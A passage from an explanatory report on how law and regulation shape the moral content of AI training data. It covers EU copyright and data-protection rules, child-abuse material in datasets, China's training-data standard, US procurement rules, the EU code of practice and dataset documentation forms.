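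The Munich and London rulings differ on whether a trained model contains its training data. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of model, so the rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but that is little reassurance to a developer operating in both countries.

The EU's highest court could settle part of this in Like Company v. Google, brought by a Hungarian publisher whose articles Google's chatbot had summarised. The questions include whether training a language model is an act of reproduction and whether Article 4 permits it, according to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026). An Advocate General, whose advice doesn't bind the court, concluded that a chatbot's reuse of press articles in real time may infringe publishers' rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates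 that opinion to November 3, 2026, and lists the case as still under deliberation. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues had urged the court to be cautious in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026).

The opt-out gives control to a website's operator, who often didn't write the text. A forum user who describes a quarrel with her sister can't edit the forum's robots.txt file, the usual means of refusing crawlers. Reddit, the source of much of the everyday moral judgement in research datasets, now restricts crawlers and sells access to companies including Google and OpenAI. Its users have no separate say in either decision, and a university that can't afford a licence may have to do without their posts.

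### Personal data and moral testimony

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable living person, even if that person has posted it publicly. A developer therefore needs a legal basis for training on it. Most developers rely on "legitimate interests", which requires a real need for the data and a fair balance between that need and the rights of the people concerned.

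Article 9 adds a stricter rule for special categories of personal data, including data that reveals someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or ethnic origin, and data about their health or sex life. It prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies.

Personal writing about right and wrong is full of such data. A man who explains under his own name why he left his church reveals a religious belief, and a woman who explains why she refused military service may reveal a philosophical one. Asking each writer for explicit consent is impossible for a corpus of billions of pages. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. But in 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities, set up to examine ChatGPT, said that the person must have clearly intended to make the information public, and that a publicly accessible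 page isn't enough to show this. People asking for moral advice also constantly write about others, as the reader who wrote to the newspaper did about her friend's husband. The exception doesn't cover that information, because the people it describes didn't make it public themselves.

Read literally, the rule might forbid general web crawling. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's highest court said that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest, one sensitive item can bring all of it under the prohibition. Regulators have avoided that conclusion in practice. In May 2025, Ireland's authority let Meta go ahead with training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, after the company made changes such as simplifying its objection form. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to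 stop the training. It compared Meta to a search engine, which must deal with other people's sensitive data once someone asks for its removal but need not find it all in advance.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training in some cases. Its opinion did not cover the special categories of personal data. The French authority's 2025 guidance on scraping recommends excluding some kinds of site likely to hold sensitive material, such as health forums. A curator who follows it loses some of the frankest writing about illness, dependence and care.

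In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to address the gap through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The proposal would confirm that legitimate interests can cover developing AI. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in a training corpus despite efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from appearing in the model's answers. The European Parliament and the member states must approve these changes before they can amend the GDPR.

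Even this more permissive rule would encourage developers to filter out personal statements of belief. They could keep a catechism or a party manifesto, which isn't personal data, but might have to remove a named believer's account of her doubts. A cautious developer's corpus would then have plenty of official doctrine and less about how people live with it. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, but it is probably small today because developers crawl first and rely on objections and redaction afterwards. Replacing names preserves more of the text than deletion does, though a detailed story can identify someone without a name.

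### Material that nobody may hold

The clearest legal limit applies to images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained image generators on LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to web pictures with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in the dataset that he suspected led to such images. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and the main detection method recognises only images already known to investigators.

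Thiel could not legally download the suspected images to check them, because knowingly possessing child abuse images is a crime in the United States and the law makes no general exception for researchers. He started with links that LAION's software had scored as unsafe and sent them to detection services such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can handle this material, then verified matches. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

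This arrangement works for images that someone has already found, but it makes independent auditing difficult. An outside researcher can't test how often a filter misses new abuse images without access to some. A university that downloads a public dataset to check it may commit an offence if the dataset contains such images. The British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce abuse images, because testers otherwise risked prosecution. That proposal concerned models, but dataset auditors face the same risk.

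Some laws also apply to text. Canada's definition of child pornography includes certain written material. In Britain it is an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which might worry a developer who saves the weapons-related documents that a filter has caught. Whether a file is legal to hold can depend on the country. There is no shared list of fingerprints for illegal text like those for images, and paraphrased text would not match one anyway.

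The results of the labelling and rewriting experiments support keeping objectionable text so that a model can learn to recognise it. But where possessing the material is a crime, a curator can lawfully only delete it, and can't archive it for later generations to reconsider. Deletion does little to distort the moral views in a corpus, because a model can learn from laws, court reports and survivors' accounts that child abuse is wrong. It matters more for auditing, because outsiders can't check much of the cleaning.

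### Does copyright push developers towards old prejudices?

The law professor Amanda Levendowski made the best-known argument that legal limits on training text affect a model's values. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), she argued that fear of lawsuits draws developers to "biased, low-friction data", meaning text that is legally safe and easy to get but unrepresentative.

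One of Levendowski's examples is the Enron emails, which the US government released while investigating the energy company's fraud. Researchers have used them widely, though they record how the staff of one Texas corporation wrote to each other. Another is the public domain, which includes works whose copyright has expired. American copyright now protects books published in 1931 or later, so the older books in the public domain come from a period when few women, poor people or members of racial minorities could get published. A model trained on them would learn the assumptions about race and sex in those books. Levendowski proposes fair use as the remedy, because developers who could lawfully train on modern copyrighted works could choose fairer and more varied ones.

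Levendowski's argument assumes that developers avoid legal risk, but the largest ones mostly didn't. According to GenLaw, dataset creators moved during the 2010s from public-domain text to text that was merely publicly available, such as fan fiction whose writers keep their copyright. Bigger datasets made better models, and the web had far more text than any library of old books. In the one older corpus with published figures, Project Gutenberg's books were a tiny share of the text. Levendowski's prediction was wrong on this point for commercial language models, though it may still hold for universities and small companies that can't afford a lawsuit.

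Permission to use modern works doesn't guarantee a fairer corpus. The web text developers took has its own imbalances, and quality filters can make them worse. Fair use would let developers include more varied writers, but it doesn't give them a reason to look for those writers.

### Which sites are closing?

Since 2023, websites that refuse crawlers have restricted the choice of text more than old copyright terms have. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used datasets, including C4. In about a year, robots.txt files came to fully restrict more than 5% of all tokens in C4 and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, but software can't easily read terms written in prose, and the Hamburg court didn't treat such a ban as a valid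 opt-out.

Which sites block AI crawlers matters more than how many do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of sites known for misinformation. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. If a crawl starts with nine pages from reputable sites for every page from a misinformation site, and all the sites are the same size, skipping every site that blocks any AI crawler lowers the ratio to about four to one. Many sites block only some crawlers, so the real change would be smaller. A developer who respects the blocks would still end up with a higher proportion of misinformation than one who ignores them.

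This supports a revised version of Levendowski's argument, in which the low-friction text is whatever its publishers want models to be trained on. Propagandists have good reason to leave their sites open to crawlers. A law-abiding developer first loses professional journalism, including much of the reporting that exposes wrongdoing.

The loss doesn't seem to make models much less capable in general. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared small models trained with and without data from sites that had opted out. The models trained without it did about as well on general knowledge, probably because other sites repeat the same facts, but did worse in specialised areas such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. The study didn't test moral views, and its result may not apply to them, because an argument in a newspaper column may be less widely repeated than a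 fact.

### Corpora built only from permitted text

Openly licensed corpora test the effect of legal limits more directly, because their makers accept those limits from the start. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and old books. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as early Llama models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

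A legally cautious developer therefore no longer has to rely on century-old books, because governments, scientists and programmers now publish a great deal of modern text under open terms. But this text is institutional and technical. Modern novels, magazine columns and personal essays, which contain much of the moral life a curator might want, are rarely openly licensed. The models did less well on some tests of everyday common sense, which is consistent with this gap, though those tests don't measure values.

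*Common Corpus* (Langlais and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Levendowski feared. Its roughly two trillion tokens include a very large collection of old books and newspapers. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that people connected with the project had to build for this material, because ordinary toxicity filters are made for modern web text. It scores passages for discrimination by race, sex, religion and disability, and for violence. The need for this classifier is good evidence that legally safe old text contains old prejudices, and that curators who rely on such text must do extra work to deal with them.

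Models trained only on historical text are the extreme case. Researchers in Zurich and elsewhere have built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens written before a chosen date. The earliest cutoff is 1913. The developers warn that the models will reproduce the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of their sources, and they consider this useful to historians studying how people justified such views. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model released in 2026, uses English text from before 1931, which is also the cutoff for the American public domain.

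These projects make it plausible that a model trained only on out-of-copyright text would have the morality of an earlier century. They are weaker evidence about a mixed corpus, in which old books are one source among many. Old text is also less uniform than Levendowski's argument suggests, since the public domain includes abolitionists and suffragists as well as their opponents, and a curator can give the reformers more weight. Privacy law adds to the incentive to use old text, because the GDPR doesn't protect the dead. A curator can use a Victorian's diary of religious doubt without the copyright and data protection restrictions that may apply to a living writer's blog on the same subject.

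## Can a government prescribe the moral content of training data?

China already prescribes the moral content of training data, mostly by listing what a corpus must leave out. In the United States, such a law would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech, so the federal government has instead set conditions in its purchasing contracts, which deal mainly with a model's answers. The European Union's voluntary code lists data filtering as one of several safety measures developers can choose from.

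### China's standard for training data

China's general rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values", in the translation Sidley published as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The twelve values, which the Communist Party adopted in 2012, include patriotism, equality, honesty and friendliness. They give a developer no practical way to decide whether a particular web page complies.

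A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the tests and took effect on November 1, 2025. The T marks it as recommended, so departing from it is not in itself an offence, but the standard supports the registration process for services that could influence public opinion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek are among the companies that helped to draft the standard.

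A developer who follows the standard takes these steps:

1. Before collecting text from a source, check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", don't collect from that source.
2. After collecting, sample the text from each source again. If more than 5% fails, don't train on it.
3. Filter all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or human spot checks.
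4. Use several sources for each language and type of data, and combine any foreign data with domestic data in a reasonable proportion. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
5. Test the model's own output. At least 90% of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks.

Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values (8) | Inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security or interests or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content the law prohibits |
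| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations |
| Violating other people's rights (7) | Harming physical or mental health; misusing someone's likeness; damaging reputation; damaging honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
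| Failing the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice (2) | Seriously inaccurate content; unhelpful content |

Text counts as "illegal and unhealthy" if it has any of the first 29 risks, so a pirated book counts against a source in the same way as a call for Tibetan independence. The standard defines the core socialist values only by what violates them, so a corpus could pass without containing any text that promotes honesty or friendliness. Most of the violations are threats to the state or public order.

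Many of the rules in the first group refer to inciting or promoting something, which lets a developer keep a historical account of terrorism while deleting a recruitment page. The rules on discrimination don't make that distinction, so a strict reader could apply them to a museum's page that reprints a racist poster to condemn it.

Appendix B describes how an assessor can check compliance:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
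|---|---|---|
| Developer's records of source checks | 10% of records | No source above the 5% limit used |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each test |
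| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to say something acceptable about the political system, so a developer can't pass by deleting everything political and training the model to change the subject. This gives the developer a reason to keep or add text that describes the system in an approved way.

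Appendix B also calls for at least 10,000 filter keywords, updated weekly. A developer can apply new keywords to a chatbot's answers immediately but can't retrain a large model every week. When the list of sensitive subjects changes quickly, filtering the training data will therefore always lag behind filtering the answers.

### How much can a sample show?

The standard sets a 5% limit for each source but no size for the developer's own sample. Suppose a developer reads 100 random pages from a website where 6% of pages are bad. The site should fail, but it passes if the sample happens to contain five bad pages or fewer. The chance of that is

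P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(100−k), summed from k = 0 to 5, which is about 0.44.

The site therefore passes about 44% of the time. A site where 4% of pages are bad, which should pass, fails about 21% of the time. The required second check helps catch bad sites. If the developer draws a fresh sample of 100 pages for it, the 6% site passes both checks only 19% of the time. A larger sample helps more. The 6% site passes a single check about 10% of the time with 1,000 pages, and less than 1% of the time with 4,000.

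These figures assume that the reader judges every page correctly. The developer might instead use a classifier that catches 90% of bad pages and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. On the site with 4% bad pages, it would flag 3.6% of all pages correctly and another 1.9% by mistake. The total is 5.5%, so the site would fail, and a larger sample would only make that wrong result more certain. For risks such as harming the national image, where careful readers could easily disagree, the choice of reader may matter more than the sample size.

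A developer can also influence the result by choosing what to treat as a source, which under the standard can be a single domain, a data provider or a whole open dataset. A website made up entirely of prohibited text fails if the developer samples it alone, but it can pass as a small part of a large dataset in which 3% of the text is prohibited. Only the later filtering can then keep the website's text from reaching the model.

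A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, seems to push developers towards the broader definition. The market regulator, SAMR, issued it as *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025). It repeats the 5% rule and adds that each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, with all text in one language counting as one type. Read literally, this allows no more than 100 sources for all the Chinese text in a corpus. A web crawl has millions of domains, so a developer could comply only by treating the whole crawl as one source. The standard's section on assessment refers instead to each *kind* of source, which would be much easier to satisfy.

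The nearest thing to a positive moral requirement is in the same document, which requires data used to align a model to fit "human values or ethics" but doesn't define them. It also recommends that developers check fine-tuning data, including prompts and text written by other models, for conflicts with those values, but assessors treat this check as optional. For pretraining data, it only limits bad text. The 2024 draft was looser, with no 5% limit, and mainly required developers to identify, record and filter risky content, according to the translation in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025).

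### Socialist values for AI companions

In 2026, China extended the requirement to chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. Five government bodies issued the measures on April 10, and they took effect on July 15. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research.

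Article 11 covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. The data must come from lawful sources and comply with the law and core socialist values, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must also clean and label the data, guard against poisoning, increase the data's diversity and assess the safety of any synthetic data.

The December 2025 draft went further, requiring the data to "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture" as well as conform to core socialist values. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would have great difficulty turning that into practical steps. A filter can look for prohibited text, but someone would have to decide which texts reflect a culture and how many are enough. A developer might have had to decide whether to count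 a Tang dynasty poem about drinking, or a Confucian passage on a wife's obedience that could also fall under the ban on gender discrimination. The final version dropped the phrase about culture and the requirement that sources be traceable.

The final measures are therefore close to the national standard in substance, but they are binding. A provider must assess its service, including how it handled its training data, before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial officials review the reports on paper each year. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for violations that harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company,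 and an order to stop the service would be a more serious penalty.

### Do the Chinese rules shape the corpus?

There is little public evidence that Chinese companies follow the rules on training data. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, given the industry's "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration". Officials can also test a chatbot's answers far more easily than they can inspect its training data, so companies that expect such tests have good reason to work on the answers first. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that regulators were testing companies' models on politically sensitive questions, and that companies were both removing problematic text from their training data and filtering answers.

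The models provide better evidence. A Chinese chatbot might avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre because its pretraining data lacked accounts of it, because post-training taught the model to refuse, or because the app deletes the answer. Each explanation predicts different behavior from a model that people can download and retrain.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the most studied case. The American company Perplexity retrained it on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and the new version discussed those topics freely. This suggests that R1 had already learned about them and that later training had suppressed the knowledge, though Perplexity's examples could also have taught it some facts. DeepSeek had also trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and Rager and others (2025) found signs of Chinese political censorship in that model.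 Meta had chosen the model's pretraining text, so the later training must have been enough to produce the censorship on its own.

Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin. If a shortage of uncensored Chinese text were the main cause, the language would probably matter more.

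Pretraining data probably influences a model's tone more than its refusals. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted news suggests that a state controlling the press can make even foreign models more favourable to it, without any rule about training data.

Most of these models are older than the 2025 standard, although a February 2024 technical document already contained the 5% rule. Newer corpora may be cleaner. But so far the visible political behaviour of Chinese models seems to come more from post-training and output filters than from what their developers left out of pretraining.

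### Is choosing training data protected speech in America?

The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech, and courts are especially hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint over another. A law banning training on text that harms the national image would almost certainly fail if choosing training data counts as speech, but no appeal court has decided whether it does.

The closest precedent is Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had limited large social media platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses which letters to print. A state, the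 majority wrote, may not interfere with such expression "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

A corpus is also a compilation of other people's words. A developer who leaves out racist pamphlets and repeats an encyclopedia seven times applies a standard for what is worth reading. On this view, a law requiring equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing pages would resemble the Texas law.

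But hardly anyone reads a training corpus, unlike a social media feed, and a selection that no audience sees may not communicate anything. Developers also describe many of their choices as technical, such as removing duplicates or picking pages that improve mathematics scores. The majority in Moody left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it uses an AI tool to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them. The same question arises when a developer uses a classifier to select billions of pages.

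Legal scholars disagree about the related question of whether a model's answers are protected. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that they generally are, because developers shape a model's output, users rely on it to produce their own speech, and readers have a right to receive information regardless of who or what wrote it. The argument about readers is the most useful for training data because it doesn't require the corpus to express anything. A ban on training with socialist literature would restrict what readers could later learn from the model. Courts have also protected materials used to produce speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

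Peter Salib argued in 2024 that a model's outputs are not protected speech. A developer doesn't know what its model will say in a given conversation and usually has no message in mind, and a capable model can be made to say almost anything. He is mainly concerned that constitutional protection would block laws against dangerous models. If he is right, selecting data is a step in building a machine, and the government could regulate it like other industrial processes.

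Salib's argument doesn't fit curation for moral content well. A company that publishes a constitution for its model, and then writes stories to teach it, has a message in mind, even if it can't foresee each sentence the model will write. Removing duplicates expresses much less. Courts might therefore protect some choices about a corpus and not others.

The few rulings so far have not decided whether a government can prescribe the moral content of training data. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words are speech. The ruling came early in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. xAI v. Bonta is about whether California can make developers disclose facts about their data, not whether it can limit which data they choose.

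Even if data selection is protected, some rules could survive. The existing ban on possessing child abuse images is secure. A narrow duty to filter out instructions for making biological weapons would restrict content, but the government could point to a grave danger and to evidence that filtering reduces it. A law that required or banned a moral or political outlook would be much harder to defend.

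### Buying models instead of regulating them

A government has more freedom as a customer than as a lawmaker. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

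On December 11, 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and collect basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training and testing. Neither the order nor the memorandum prescribes what training data to use. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private marketplace.

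The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, then spent much of 2026 drafting a standard clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points. The agency released its final text at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and so has the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments".

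A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" its model to answer factual questions, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The word "train" means the clause covers the corpus, but a contractor can meet much of the requirement through post-training or a system prompt, which cost far less than a new corpus.

The agency kept strong powers over the model's output. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. A contractor must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the output. If the government ends an order because of a breach, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards the cost of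 removing the model.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before the agency completes formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause covers contracts in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's purely internal use of AI. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The Defense Department has its own guidance, a memo to its purchasing officials that supports the same two principles, as Harper (2026) reported on October 23 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

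The final wording is less open to abuse than the earlier drafts, because accuracy is easier to test than the absence of ideology. But it is still unclear what counts as "unsolicited ideological content". Suppose an official asks for a history of a housing programme, and the model's answer includes the fact that the programme excluded Black families. One reviewer could call that relevant, and another could call it unsolicited ideology. A contractor who can't predict the reviewer's judgement may train the model to leave such facts out.

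The Constitution also limits what the government can demand as a buyer. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Under that ruling, the government may decide what it pays for but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. Most developers sell the same underlying model to everyone, so a contract that dictated its pretraining data would also change what private customers received. Such a contract would be easier to challenge than one that called for a special configuration for officials.

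### Filtering in the EU's code of practice

The EU AI Act doesn't tell developers which moral views a corpus may contain. It comes closest in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Signatories promise to adopt suitable safety measures that withstand attempts to get round them. The first example is "filtering and cleaning training data, including data that might result in undesirable model propensities". The code's example of such a propensity is unfaithful chain-of-thought traces, where a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. Other listed measures include monitoring inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse certain requests.

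That wording covers more than dangerous knowledge. A signatory could cite the code when removing stories about deceitful AI systems. But the code lists filtering only as an example, so a signatory could use other adequate measures instead. There is also much better evidence that filtering works for knowledge than for tendencies.

The code names four severe risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; serious cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A page arguing for or against polygamy is unrelated to any of them. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act itself, but not simply for leaving a particular kind of opinion in the data.

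The Act sets a stricter data rule for developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They have to examine training data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The rule involves a value judgment about data, since it treats some patterns in past hiring decisions as wrong. But it concerns the effects of a particular system and doesn't apply to the whole corpus of a general-purpose model.

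### Russia and other states

Russia has a list of official values similar to China's, set out in a 2022 presidential decree. These "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" include patriotism, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Vladimir Putin has complained that Western models reflect Western data and ignore Russian culture. In March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft AI law that would link large models to these values and give special status to "sovereign" models developed in Russia on data assembled there. Russia doesn't appear to have a detailed test for training text comparable to China's 5% rule.

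A rule about where training data comes from would be easier to check than one about values, but it would not guarantee particular moral content. Russian-language text includes Tolstoy's pacifism and decades of dissident writing as well as state television, and a developer would still have to choose among them. Russia's laws against "discrediting" the army or promoting same-sex relationships already limit what people there can publish, and therefore what a crawler can find.

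Other governments influence training data through funding, as Switzerland does with Apertus. Public funding lets a state support neglected languages and add legal or historical collections without restricting private developers. It can also favour an official view of history, but citizens can compare the resulting model with others.

### What each system controls

| | Direct target | Who has to comply | How officials can check | Main consequence |
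|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Share of prohibited text in training data, and the model's answers | Services that could influence public opinion, and AI companions | Records, samples of data and test questions | Failure to register, or suspension of the service |
| United States | Answers of models that agencies buy | Federal contractors | Vendors' documents and automated tests | Suspension or loss of the contract |
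| European Union | Severe risks from the most capable models, with filtering as one option | Developers of those models, who may sign the code or show compliance another way | Safety documents and evaluations | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
| Russia (draft law) | Official values, and where models and data come from | Developers of large models | No detailed public test of training text | Loss of special status for models that don't qualify |

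Xin (2026) compares rules for AI companions in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and describes the Chinese approach as building values into a system's design. In Xin's account, American state laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave the relationship to the user, intervening only in extreme cases such as self-harm. That contrast is fair for companion chatbots but overstates the difference for American policy as a whole, since Executive Order 14319 also reflects a view of what a model's values should be. The larger difference is that an American company can decline a federal contract and still sell its model to the public, whereas a Chinese company that fails its assessment may have no lawful way to offer the service at home.

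## What do dataset documents record, and can their claims be checked?

Researchers and companies have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset to people who train models on it. The main forms cover where the data came from and how its makers changed it. None has a field specifically for the moral views the data contains, though several have a field where a curator could describe them. Developers leave out much of this information, and a completed form is only its writer's account of the data. Outsiders can test some of the claims, but the stronger tests require the corpus, the model's parameters or both, and few commercial developers share these.

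### What the forms ask

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, collection, cleaning and maintenance. Some would bring out moral content indirectly, such as who paid for the dataset, whether it contains offensive text, whether it reveals people's religious beliefs or political opinions, and whether the creators saved the raw data. A later wording of the questions, reproduced in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024), also covers whether the way creators collected or cleaned the data could lead to stereotyping or unfair treatment. Gebru and colleagues want people to answer by hand, because the questions are partly meant to make creators think about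 what they are doing.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed documenting language datasets with data statements, which record who wrote or spoke the text and who labelled it. They also include a "curation rationale". According to *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021), this should explain which texts the creators chose, what keywords or filters they used, and why.

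The guide tells writers to state when information is unknown, as it often is with web text. The typical data statement in *DaN+* (2021), a Danish dataset, gives the age range, native languages and social class of its four annotators, but lists the gender, age, ethnicity and class of its social media users as unknown. A web corpus would lack the same information for nearly all its authors.

*Data Cards* (2022) presents a template in which dataset creators record their motives and list suitable and unsuitable uses. A curator could use it to warn that a collection of Victorian sermons is poorly suited to training a counselling chatbot.

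The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, proposed a more commercial form of dataset documentation with eight items. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists them as source, legal rights, privacy, date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 members, including Walmart and Pfizer, wrote the version published in July 2024.

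Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, from the industry consortium MLCommons. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires every description to give the dataset's name, creator, date, licence and web address, a short summary, and a list of its files. Version 1.1, published in January 2026, can also record what a dataset came from, who changed it, and which uses its owner permits.

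### Which are in use?

Croissant is the most widespread format. The Open Data Institute, which helped write version 1.1, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face alone, and names Common Crawl among the new adopters. But a site can generate these descriptions automatically from whatever documentation exists, so the number is weak evidence of how much care went into them.

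Datasheets, data statements and data cards are still voluntary templates, which dataset creators shorten and adapt. The Data & Trust Alliance's provenance standards are at an earlier stage. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes the company's use of them in its process for approving new datasets. The standards body OASIS took over their development, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft to public comment until June 12, 2026. A separate international standard on data provenance had reached its final draft by July, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 5181* (2026).

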